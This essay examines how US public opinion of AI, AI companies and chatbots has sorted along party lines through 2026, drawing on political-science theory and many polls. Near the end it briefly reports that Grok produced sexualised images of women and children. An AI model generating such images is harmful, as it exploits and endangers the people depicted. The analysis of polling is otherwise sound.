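# Party Politics and Public Opinion of AI: Views of Companies and Chatbots, and the Prospects for Bipartisan AI Safety

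## How opinions come to follow party lines

Public opinion of artificial intelligence (AI) covers people's views of the technology, the companies that build it and the chatbots through which most people encounter it. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans hold nearly all elected offices, and on many subjects, such as taxes and abortion, a person's party often predicts their views. AI is a newer subject, and it is less obvious which side a loyal Democrat or Republican should take. Whether opinions of AI also come to follow party lines matters for AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. AI safety laws are probably easier to pass and to keep if voters in both parties want them.

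Most of the political argument about particular chatbots concerns four companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and brought chatbots to a mass audience. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok.

### Sorting, polarization and dislike

Partisan sorting means that people's opinions come to line up with their party, whether or not opinion in the whole country changes. In a country with two parties of 100 voters each, for example, 50 voters in each party might worry about AI at first, and some years later 35 in one party and 65 in the other. The total is still 100 of 200 voters, but the party gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of each party giving a particular answer, has grown from 0 to 30.

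Polarization means that opinions move towards opposite extremes, and it can happen without sorting. Suppose each party has 100 voters, of whom 25 are terrified of AI, 25 think the worry is absurd, and 50 are somewhere in between. If half of the middle group moves to each extreme, opinion polarizes, but the gap between the parties is still zero because both now have 50 voters at each extreme.

The political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, draws the same distinction and argues that the American public has mostly sorted. His main example is abortion. Since 1972, a survey has asked Americans in which of six circumstances a woman should be able to get a legal abortion. The average number of circumstances stayed near four for about four decades, even though Democrats and Republicans drew apart after 1992. Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After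 All?* (2013), a reply to Fiorina, argues that sorting and polarization are parts of the same phenomenon, because Americans became more polarized as they became better sorted. Even if that is right about the country's recent history, a widening party gap on AI would not by itself show that anyone had become more extreme.

Dislike of the other party is also distinct from disagreement on issues. Mason (2015) found that sorting had increased social hostility between the camps more than it had made their positions on issues extreme, so Americans may agree on many things and still not get along. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, cites other researchers who also hold that people can dislike the other party without holding extreme opinions on issues. A Democrat and a Republican could therefore support the same AI law even if they strongly disliked each other.

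The figures 35 and 65 could also have arisen in different ways. Perhaps 15 people in each party changed their minds about AI. Or perhaps 15 worried voters left the first party for the second while 15 unworried voters moved the other way, which would produce the same 30-point gap without anyone changing their mind. Over decades, older voters also die and younger ones with more consistent views replace them. Changing one's mind seems to be the more common route. Political scientist Matthew Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* traces how liberals came to identify with the Democrats and conservatives with the Republicans from the 1970s on. In an appendix, Levendusky reports that 75% of the people who sorted between 1994 and 1996 changed their ideology and kept their party.

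### How a new issue acquires party sides

The standard account of this process comes mostly from John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). It starts from the premise that people rarely hold fixed attitudes on specific issues. When an interviewer asks, they form an answer on the spot from whatever ideas come to mind most easily. One person asked about AI might think of a daughter's homework, another of a layoff at work, and either might answer differently next month.

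Zaller's model of how people form opinions has three stages: receive, accept and sample. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, people who pay more attention to an issue are more likely to encounter and understand political messages about it. People accept most of the messages they receive, and resist one only if they know enough to notice that it comes from the opposing side or conflicts with what they already believe. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they sample from the ideas they have accepted.

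The two kinds of message that matter most here are party cues and frames. A party cue, such as a leader's endorsement or attack, signals to people which side their party is on. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. For example, people can describe the same AI bill as protection for children or as a burden on American firms competing with China, without mentioning a party. Frames can have large effects over time. In the 1960s and 1970s, for instance, politicians and the media began to present poverty as a question about race, and attitudes to redistribution became tied to attitudes to race.

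When people's opinions are weak at the start, they begin to sort by party once leaders take sides. Fiorina reads the research as showing that politicians and activists sort first, without waiting for popular demand, and that the attentive part of the public notices and sorts later. It is less clear where leaders get their own positions. In the 1992 book, Zaller gave a large role to scientifically minded experts. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) withdrew that claim and gave the role to interest groups and activists instead. On abortion, feminists won a place in the Democratic Party despite initial resistance from its established members, including union leaders. Religious conservatives did something similar among Republicans in the 1980s. If AI follows this pattern, it matters a good deal which groups align with which party, and people may respond to a bill out of party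 loyalty, based on who backs it, before they have read it.

Next, attentive partisans have to learn the cue, which they can do only if it is clear. In the early 1970s, both parties in Congress had many opponents and many supporters of legal abortion, so voters would have struggled to find a party line to follow. Levendusky (2009) tested this idea in *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters* by asking people for their opinions on several policies. Some first saw a chart in which the two parties' members of Congress overlapped, others saw one in which the parties were far apart, and a control group saw no chart. Seeing the parties clearly separated made people's opinions match their party's positions more consistently. The effect was small but statistically significant.

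The pattern is strongest among the most attentive people. Zaller gives the example of the federal budget deficit. In December 2007, under the Republican George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important. In December 2011, under the Democrat Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to say so. Both times the gap was widest among the best informed. Deep values are unlikely to explain this, since they would have had to swap parties in four years. A party gap can also change direction, as the one on AI did in the Pew Research Center's surveys.

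Ordinary party supporters follow more slowly than activists, if at all. Party activists had begun to divide over abortion before the Supreme Court made it a constitutional right in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades to line up with their parties. The public may also come to believe that one party handles an issue better than the other, which is called issue ownership. This can happen even where the two parties' voters want much the same thing.

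### Testing cues with Trump's own statements

When a Republican takes a conservative position, it is usually difficult to tell whether they are following the party or conservative principles, because both favour the same position. Donald Trump has at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions, which makes it possible to separate the two. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2018) used his real statements of both kinds. If Republicans answer from ideology, hearing that Trump backs a liberal policy should not make them like it. Yet many moved towards the liberal position when they heard that Trump held it, and towards the conservative one when they heard that he held that. Those most likely to follow him in either direction were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and people who described themselves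 as conservatives. The result for self-described conservatives is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that Republicans answer from principle.

The same researchers repeated the test in 2018 on a new sample of 978 people (Barber and Pope, 2023, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*). They asked about 20 issues, including whether to raise the minimum wage to over $10 an hour. For each person and each question, they randomly chose whether the text mentioned a liberal position of Trump's, a conservative one or none. They scored a liberal answer as 1, a conservative answer as −1 and "don't know" as 0.

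On that scale, according to the replication's online supplement, the liberal cue moved Republicans 0.24 in the liberal direction and the conservative cue moved them 0.15 in the conservative direction. Democrats barely moved in either condition. A person who switches from opposing to supporting a policy moves by 2, so a shift of 0.24 would result if 12 in 100 Republicans switched sides, or if 24 in 100 went from "don't know" to the liberal answer. The cue was strong enough to matter where opinion is closely divided, but most Republicans still gave the answer they would have given without it.

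The new study also asked people, several weeks beforehand, how much they cared about each issue. The liberal cue moved answers by 0.32 among Republicans who did not care at all about an issue and by 0.22 among those who cared very much. The conservative cue moved them by 0.06 and 0.18, respectively. Caring about an issue seems to make people harder to push against their party's usual direction and easier to push along it. The margins of error overlap, so I would not rely on the exact sizes. Barber and Pope add that they cannot separate the effect of Trump himself from that of the Republican Party.

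Other experiments have found further limits on the influence of party cues. In a study reported by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), Democrats would follow their party to either side of a choice between sales taxes and income taxes, until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. In the same study, cues had less influence on policies whose ideological direction was plain from the start. In three survey experiments, described in Joshua Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, people followed their party much less after reading that lobbyists and donors were behind its position. AI policy is mostly unfamiliar and often has no plain left or right side, so cues ought to work well on it. But AI companies lobby a great deal, and voters who know that may discount what their leaders tell them.

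### The rival account: values first, leaders second

People may instead form opinions from their values and interests, and then support whichever leaders share them. A worker who fears losing a job to AI, for example, would look for a politician who promises to do something about it. Zaller concedes that a single survey cannot rule this out. The best-informed Democrats and Republicans disagree most consistently across issues, which could be because they absorb the most cues or because they have thought hardest about what their values imply.

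Separating the two accounts calls for a panel survey, which interviews the same people before and after the parties take their positions. If party cues shape opinion, people's party at the start should predict their later opinions, whereas if values explain the alignment, their opinions at the start should predict their later party.

Zaller's review of studies that interviewed the same people about abortion more than once finds that some changed their opinion to match their party and others changed party to match their opinion. Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman found that informed partisans who did not care much about abortion changed their opinions to match their party's. Among those who did care, some changed their opinion and some changed party. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels studied people interviewed in both 1982 and 1997. The correlation between party and abortion attitudes (0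 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) rose from 0.07 to 0.22 overall, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. Yet abortion attitudes were almost as stable over those fifteen years as party loyalty. Achen and Bartels concluded that women, who on average knew and cared more about the issue, were more likely than men to change party over it.

The Vietnam War offers clearer evidence that people follow cues from political leaders. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed American liberals became more favourable to the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. If liberals had been slowly reasoning from shared values, the two groups should not have moved in opposite directions. The split makes sense if moderately informed liberals were hearing mainly the prominent pro-war message, while highly informed liberals had picked up a newer, less prominent message from antiwar leaders.

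By contrast, *The Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences* (Blatte, Piccoli and Zachem, 2024) found that a candidate's policies mattered more than a leader's endorsement. In October 2022, the researchers described a fictional Republican candidate for Congress to 1,346 adults, randomly varying the candidate's policies and Trump's endorsement. Conventional Republican policies raised Republicans' stated likelihood of voting for the candidate by 16 points. The endorsement raised it by 5 points, which could have been chance. But when the candidate held positions more typical of a Democrat, an endorsement raised Republican support by 11 points. The study tested support for an unfamiliar candidate, and people could easily judge such candidates by their policies while taking their own policy views from leaders they already trust. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz, writing for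 YouGov in 2012, found that in real campaigns voters' earlier policy views rarely changed their votes. Voters chose a candidate for some other reason, such as the economy, and then adopted the candidate's positions.

On balance, the evidence suggests that most people take cues from party leaders on most issues, except on issues where many voters already hold strong views. But leaders guess at those views in advance. Zaller recounts that President Kennedy doubted in 1963 that the United States could stay in Vietnam, but expected voters to punish any president who let it fall to communism. A politician who comes out against an AI company may be leading opinion or may have guessed it correctly.

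### What a survey, an experiment and a case record can prove

A single survey measures what people say at one time, and repeated surveys show whether the gap between the parties has grown, but neither shows why. Levendusky points out that when politicians move apart, they also change which issues they stress and how they frame them, so any of these changes could explain a trend in the polls. If each round has new respondents, the surveys also can't show whether people changed their opinions or switched parties.

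In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different versions of a question or message. Since the groups are alike on average, any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the version they saw. This is good evidence of cause, but the setting is rather artificial because everyone reads the message, usually once, and answers moments later. Outside the experiment, many people never hear the message, or hear the other side's at the same time. Small groups also make real effects easy to miss. Blatte and colleagues calculated that if the Trump effect among Republicans was as large as they estimated, their study had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

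A case record is a dated account of what particular people did, such as speeches, votes, posts and company announcements. It can rule out a supposed cause that came too late. It can also show that a senator attacked a chatbot before a poll moved, but not how many voters noticed or whether the poll would have moved anyway.

Researchers can sometimes compare the same voters' opinions before and after parties take positions. In 2015 New Zealand's prime minister, who led the centre-right National Party, campaigned to change the national flag, and the leader of the centre-left Labour Party opposed the change. A long-running study had asked voters about the flag in 2013 and asked again in 2016. The Association for Psychological Science's *Voters’ Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions* reports that opinions had shifted towards the parties' positions. This is close to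 observing the effect of a party cue outside an experiment, though researchers could not keep a control group from hearing about the flag debate.

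## Repeated surveys: how the party gap on AI reversed

In 2021, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were, but by 2026 Democrats were more worried. The best evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organisation that has asked national samples of American adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the percentage in each party who chose "more concerned than excited" (Pew Research Center, 2026). Each party includes the independents who lean towards it.

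| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | 14 (Republicans more concerned) |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | 14 (Republicans more concerned) |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | 13 (Republicans more concerned) |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | 9 (Republicans more concerned) |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 1 (Democrats more concerned) |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | 7 (Democrats more concerned) |

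### Sorting behind a flat national figure

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as chatbots reached a mass audience, concern about AI rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between the parties hardly changed.

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% to 49%, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 56%. A 13-point gap with Republicans more concerned became a 7-point gap with Democrats more concerned, a swing of 20 points. The share among all adults was 52% in both years, because the two parties are about the same size once they include leaners and the changes nearly cancelled out. The shift was almost entirely partisan sorting, which the national figure alone doesn't show.

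Democrats and Republicans now differ mostly in whether they are more concerned than excited about AI or feel both equally. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Republicans who felt both equally rose from 31% to 40%, while the share who were more excited than concerned went from 9% to 10%. Among Democrats, the share who felt both equally fell from 40% to 34%, and the share who were more excited fell from 12% to 9%. Since about a tenth of each party is more excited than concerned, the gap does not look like polarization, at least on this question.

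Chance cannot account for a 20-point swing. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives margins of error of 2.3 points for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats in Pew's February 2026 survey, which implies a margin of a little over 3 points for the gap between them. If the yearly surveys are about as precise, a change in the gap from one year to another has to exceed about 4.5 points to stand out from chance. The small narrowing from 2023 to 2024 could therefore be noise. The 1-point difference in June 2025 was a tie, and *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) described it as one. The 7-point gap in June 2026 is probably real.

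### Who moved, and on what else

Most of the change was among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change among moderate and conservative Democrats, or among moderate and liberal Republicans. Zaller's account would predict something like this, since committed partisans tend to pay more attention to politics and pick up party cues sooner. Personal experience of AI explains the pattern less well, because moderates can also be laid off or have a bad experience with a chatbot. Chatbot use is also similar in both parties, at 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in February 2026.

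The party gap on jobs also reversed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Two years later the figures were 68% and 75%, a 19-point swing in the gap. Here nearly all the change was among Democrats, so the national figure rose too, from 64% to 71%.

The biggest swing was in confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in it. By February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues report, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, a 29-point swing in the gap between the parties. The parties did not differ meaningfully in 2024 on whether American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in them.

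The result for government is the least surprising of these, because Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president in the meantime. In March 2025, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats seem to distrust the people in charge in Washington more than they distrust regulation.

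### How wide the gap is

Other pollsters ask different questions and mostly find wider gaps than Pew's 7 points. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, according to Newsmax, Republicans were 33% positive about AI and 33% negative, while Democrats were 20% positive and 56% negative, a 23-point gap in negative views. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September survey in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". That gap may be wider than Pew's because "very serious" is a strong view, while even a mildly worried Republican can choose Pew's "more concerned than excited".

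Independents' views of AI do not always fall between those of Democrats and Republicans. In April 2026, 64% of independents had an unfavourable opinion of AI, slightly more than the 61% of Democrats, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. Some of the hostility to AI therefore comes from people without strong party loyalty.

Even the wider gaps on AI are small compared with those on climate change, the usual example of an issue on which opinion has split along party lines. In recent years, Democrats and Republicans have been roughly 50 points apart on whether climate change is a major threat to the country. Leaders of the two parties have argued over climate for decades, but neither party has settled on a position on AI, so voters have had less consistent cues to follow.

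### Which party people trust on AI

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, but neither party has a clear advantage with voters on the issue. NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March which party would do a better job of dealing with AI. Republicans got 20% and Democrats 19%, while 24% thought the parties were about the same and 33% thought neither would do well. The parties also tied on the economy, at 40% each, so about twice as many voters picked a party on that issue as on AI. Voters clearly favored one party on some other issues, with Republicans leading by 27 points on border security and Democrats by 20 on healthcare. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the survey, called AI "up for grabs".

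The wording of these questions affects the answers a good deal. When Fox News polled voters in April, 51% said Democrats would handle AI better, 46% said Republicans, and only 3% named neither party. Among Republicans, 84% named their own party. People without a real opinion probably fell back on party loyalty when pressed to choose, since it seems unlikely that so many voters formed a view in seven weeks.

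In September the New York Times and Siena College interviewed 1,503 likely voters, of whom 42% trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. The difference is within the poll's margin of error, but Rothschild (2026) pointed out in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that this was the only issue on which Republicans led. The same voters preferred Democratic candidates for Congress by close to 9 points and trusted Democrats more on healthcare by 60% to 36%, according to Fox 5 NY's *Democrats gaining advantage ahead of midterms as Trump's ratings sink* (2026). A near tie on AI was therefore a fairly good result for Republicans. Trust on AI also varied widely by age, with Republicans leading by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailing by 32 among those under 30.

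Two events soon afterwards might have broken the tie. The day after the interviews ended, Trump came out against all AI regulation, according to a New York Times report that Infobae published in Spanish as *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). Then, on 29 September, leading AI companies signed an accord of voluntary commitments with the White House.

*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a survey by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, was conducted on 1–5 October, just after the accord. It found that 32% of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI, 23% trusted "Trump and Republicans" more, and 44% trusted neither or were unsure. Navigator named Trump in the question, and only 33% approved of how he was handling AI while 52% disapproved, so it would be a mistake to read the result as an 11-point shift since the New York Times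 poll. Much of that disapproval came before the accord. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on 14 September, found that 57% thought he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March.

The more consistent result across these polls is that many people pick neither party. In Navigator's polling, 44% did so on AI, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. AI is still a minor issue for most voters. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% of people in Navigator's September survey named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December 2025, while 60% named inflation and the cost of living. Slightly more people thought Trump and congressional Republicans were focused on AI (19%) than thought congressional Democrats were (13%).

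The November midterms, which put Democrats in control of Congress, have so far added little evidence on this point. Most voters opposed building data centres, the large computing sites that run AI, in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But opposition to a local data centre does not show which party voters trust on AI. Pew's latest survey of concern about AI dates from June, before both the accord and the election.

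### Explanations and their timing

An explanation of the reversal has to account for both a fall in Republican concern and a rise in Democratic concern that began a year later. Republican concern fell by 4 points from 2023 to 2024, by 5 points the next year and by only 1 point the year after that. Democratic concern did not change from 2023 to 2024, then rose by 5 points in each of the next two years.

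Trump's embrace of AI may help explain the 20-point swing. He returned to office in January 2025, and his administration made American leadership in AI a priority. Half of the swing took place between the 2024 survey and June 2025, about when partisans would have been learning his position. That fits the experiments by Barber and Pope, in which many Republicans moved towards whatever position they heard Trump held. But the fit is imperfect, because Republican concern may already have been slipping under Biden, and it hardly fell from 2025 to 2026 even though the administration kept promoting AI. Perhaps most of the Republicans who were ready to follow Trump had already done so.

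In Navigator's surveys, Republicans' net favourability towards AI (the share with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one) was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in early October. The September low came at about the time that AI researchers were warning of an existential threat and executives were calling for a slowdown. The recovery came just after Trump's summit with AI companies, at which he argued that they should regulate themselves. Republicans may have been taking a cue from him. However, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit's most publicised result, an order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence", and men over 55, not all of whom are Republicans, also became more favourable to AI by 22 points. If about 400 Republicans answered each survey, which would be normal for a national sample of 1,000, chance alone could plausibly produce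 a change of up to about 13 points, only slightly less than the 16-point recovery.

The change of president may help explain the reversal, because people tend to worry more about the state of the country when the other party runs it, as they did about the budget deficit under Bush and Obama. The direction of the gap in every Pew survey fits this pattern. Republicans were more concerned in all four years under Biden, and Democrats were equally or more concerned in both years under Trump. The change also explains why Democratic concern started to rise only after 2024, and why the swing was largest on confidence in the government. It explains the answers about jobs less well, since respondents were asked to look 20 years ahead, well past the end of Trump's term. The surveys also cover only one change of president, and the new president champions AI, so they cannot separate Democrats' reaction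 to a Republican president from their reaction to his support for the industry.

The backlash against data centres came too late to have closed the gap. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% by July 2026, but Republicans and Democrats had been level on AI since June 2025. Data centres could at most have contributed to the last few points of the rise in Democratic concern.

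Data centres also divide the parties, in a rather different way. In the New York Times poll, 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building them. Many Republicans who want AI to advance do not want a data centre nearby. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC survey of supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement. Nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, but only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of home.

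Data centres may still help make AI a party issue in elections. In TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers found that opponents of local data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This is a correlation from one August survey, so some opponents may have got their view from Democratic candidates they already liked.

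**Jobs.** Fear of losing work could explain part of the rise in Democrats' concern about AI, since the share who expect fewer jobs went up by 17 points in two years. It cannot explain why fewer Republicans were concerned about AI overall in 2026 than in 2024, because about as many expected job losses in both years. News about layoffs reaches both parties, so something else must have led them to draw different conclusions from it. Cues from leaders are an obvious candidate. Trump, for example, has compared warnings about AI and jobs to earlier fears about the internet and robots.

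Age differences are too small to explain the party gap. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect society negatively, compared with 35% to 39% of older groups. If young people lean Democratic, their pessimism will raise the Democratic figure. But even if people under 30 made up a fifth of Democrats and only a tenth of Republicans, and were 15 points more concerned than everyone else, age would create a gap of only 1.5 points. The age pattern also differs between polls. In Boudreau's September figures, people over 55 were the more negative group.

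The change of president and Trump's support for AI best fit the timing of the reversal, and both probably contributed to it. Worries about jobs and data centres may have added to Democratic concern in the past year or so.

### Changed minds or changed parties?

None of these surveys can show how many people changed their opinion. Pew's 2026 figures would look the same if nobody had changed their opinion since 2023, but 10% of Republicans, all of them concerned about AI, had become Democrats and an equal number of unconcerned Democrats had become Republicans.

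It is hard to believe that AI caused party switching on that scale. In the New York Times poll, fewer than 1% of voters said that AI or data centres would be the most important issue in deciding their vote. But people may switch parties over something else, such as prices, and take their views on AI with them. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that 63% of men under 55 had a favourable view of AI in December 2025. If some of these men had moved towards the Republicans since 2023, Republican concern would have dropped for reasons unrelated to AI. Independents who lean to a party can also move in and out of its column fairly easily. Levendusky found that most people who sorted in the 1990s kept their party. This suggests that most of the shift on AI came from people changing their minds, but the finding is about a different period and about ideology in general.

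Pew may be able to settle the matter by comparing the answers of people who took its surveys in both 2023 and 2026. It draws its samples from a panel of people who have agreed to take surveys regularly, so some of them probably answered in both years. So far it has published only the yearly totals for each party.

Some of the long-run trend may also reflect a change in what people think of as AI. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, but when Pew asked in 2026 what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots.

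Pew's question is also about AI in daily life rather than its most serious dangers. A Republican who is relaxed about chatbots at work may still fear a loss of human control. Most adults think AI is developing too fast, according to a September poll by the research centre AP-NORC (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

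## Surveys about named companies and chatbots

People can dislike AI and still think well of a company that builds it, or the reverse. The most detailed ratings of AI companies by party come from the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of 100 well-known companies by the news outlet Axios and the polling firm Harris. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 it was 12 points higher, according to Axios. Republicans' scores for Meta, X, TikTok and the chipmaker Nvidia also rose relative to Democrats' scores. The parties' scores for Anthropic differed by only 1 point in 2026. That was the company's first year in the poll (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

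### How much a 12-point gap means

Harris built the ranking from two surveys (The Harris Poll, 2026). In December 2025 it asked 6,226 Americans which two companies had the best reputation and which two had the worst, and the 100 companies named most often made the list. Between 13 February and 3 March 2026, a second sample of 18,523 people said which of the 100 they knew. Each person then rated the reputation of two companies they were at least somewhat familiar with. The ratings covered six dimensions, which Harris combined into a single score. About 325 people rated each company.

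The more individual ratings vary, the larger the party gap that chance could produce. Suppose that the standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically fall from the average, is 20 points, and that the 325 raters include 130 Republicans and 130 Democrats. Each party's average then has a standard error of 20/√130, or about 1.75 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1.75² + 1.75²), or about 2.5 points, and a 95% margin of error of about twice that, or 5 points.

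On these assumptions, OpenAI's true gap in 2026 was probably between 7 and 17 points. Anthropic's could have been anywhere from 6 points in one party's favour to 4 points in the other's, so it can't be distinguished from zero. The margin of error for the difference between two gaps is wider, about 7 points, because both are uncertain. The difference between OpenAI's gap and Anthropic's exceeds that margin, and so does the 11-point growth in OpenAI's gap if the 2024 poll was about as large as the 2026 one.

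Axios singled out OpenAI because its gap was so striking, and the most striking figure in a long list tends to be somewhat exaggerated. In a poll of 100 companies, about five would show gaps of more than 5 points by luck even if the parties agreed about all of them. Luck alone would almost never produce a 12-point gap, but a repeat of the poll might well show a smaller gap for OpenAI.

The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) gives an average party gap of 2.3 points for the ten companies with the best reputations. OpenAI's gap is about five times as wide. Harris cites the decline in the top-ten average from 2.55 a year earlier and concludes that Americans now prefer politically neutral brands. But with a margin of error of 5 points, chance would produce an average gap of about 2 points even if the parties agreed completely, so the decline is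 too small to mean much.

Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) reported that OpenAI ranked 68th in 2024, and the company ranked 68th again in 2026. Its unchanged rank resembles Pew's flat national figure for concern about AI, but it is weaker evidence of sorting because a company's rank also depends on how the other 99 companies are doing.

Companies with narrow party gaps generally had better scores, and Anthropic ranked 15th. Nvidia was an exception, coming fourth overall even though its gap had widened. Axios (2026) lists it among Republicans' favourites for the second year running, along with Musk's SpaceX.

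Harris attributes Democrats' growing doubts to worries about jobs, the environment and concentrated wealth, and Republicans' trust partly to the Trump administration's embrace of AI. Its evidence on jobs comes from separate surveys in April and May, in which 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. That 8-point difference is too small to explain much of the 12-point gap between the parties on OpenAI. Even if people with this fear rated OpenAI 20 points lower than everyone else did, the difference would account for less than 2 of the 12 points.

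Most of Harris's respondents had probably rated Anthropic before Trump took a side in the dispute over military use of Claude. He ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology on 27 February, according to PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). By then, 14 of the 19 days of Harris's fieldwork had passed. Anthropic's 1-point gap, which Axios mentions alongside the dispute, is therefore weak evidence that the dispute left Republicans' views unchanged.

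### Who has heard of these companies

Harris asks people to rate only companies they already know, which matters much more for Anthropic than for Google. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked 2,187 registered voters which technology companies on a list they had heard of. At least 92% had heard of each of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The figure was 74% for OpenAI, 54% for Nvidia, 47% for Anthropic, 42% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 15% for xAI. Few people seem to have been guessing, since only 1.8% said they had heard of Moros, a company the researchers had made up.

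Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic and 10 points more likely to have heard of OpenAI, but there was no substantial gap for xAI. The gaps are probably partly due to Democrats following AI more closely in general. A few weeks earlier, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans had heard a lot about chatbots. Education is another likely reason, because people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely to have heard of Anthropic than those with at most a high school degree. News of the dispute may also have reached more Democrats.

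The Republicans who rated Anthropic for Harris may therefore have been unusual. Suppose that 35 of every 100 Republicans know the company, mostly because they work with software and like Claude, while the other 65 would dislike it if they learned of its quarrel with Trump. Harris would get ratings only from people like the 35 and would find almost no gap between the parties. The gap could then grow as the company became better known, even if none of the original 35 changed their minds.

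Anthropic's ratings were also less favorable in a poll that did not screen people for familiarity in this way. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters about eight technology companies, which the polling firm co/efficient conducted for the consultancy in early May. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI all had more negative than positive ratings, by between 20 and 42 points. Asked which company they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% picked none of the eight or were unsure, and Google led with 10%. Veleonis advises companies on public opinion, so it has some interest in finding that they have a problem. The poll also used a different question and reached people by text message and landline two months after Harris, so the difference in who rated the companies may not fully explain the results.

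People know chatbots better than they know the companies behind them. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT, 51% of Claude and 51% of Grok. The list gave the developers' names in brackets, and "Elon Musk" next to Grok, which probably raised recognition. Still, 51% is far above the 15% of voters who knew of xAI. Very few people can give an informed answer to a question about xAI, but many more may have an opinion of Grok, or at least of Musk.

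Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) gives some idea of how much people know about the companies they rate. Between 23 March and 3 April, the firm had 1,087 adults speak their answers into a microphone instead of choosing from a list. When asked whether they had strong feelings about six AI companies, most had little to say, because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart. Some of those who did have opinions praised Anthropic for its stance on military use, while xAI and the data-analysis company Palantir drew the most criticism.

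Answers about Grok depended more on what people already thought of Musk than on the chatbot. People were asked what they thought of Musk owning Grok, which strongly encouraged them to answer this way. But the result suggests how opinion of a chatbot that few people use could split by party, if people judge it by its owner. Views of what a chatbot has done can be less partisan. When Slingshot told people that Grok had produced sexualised images of women and children, it found anger across political lines.

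### Who uses which chatbot

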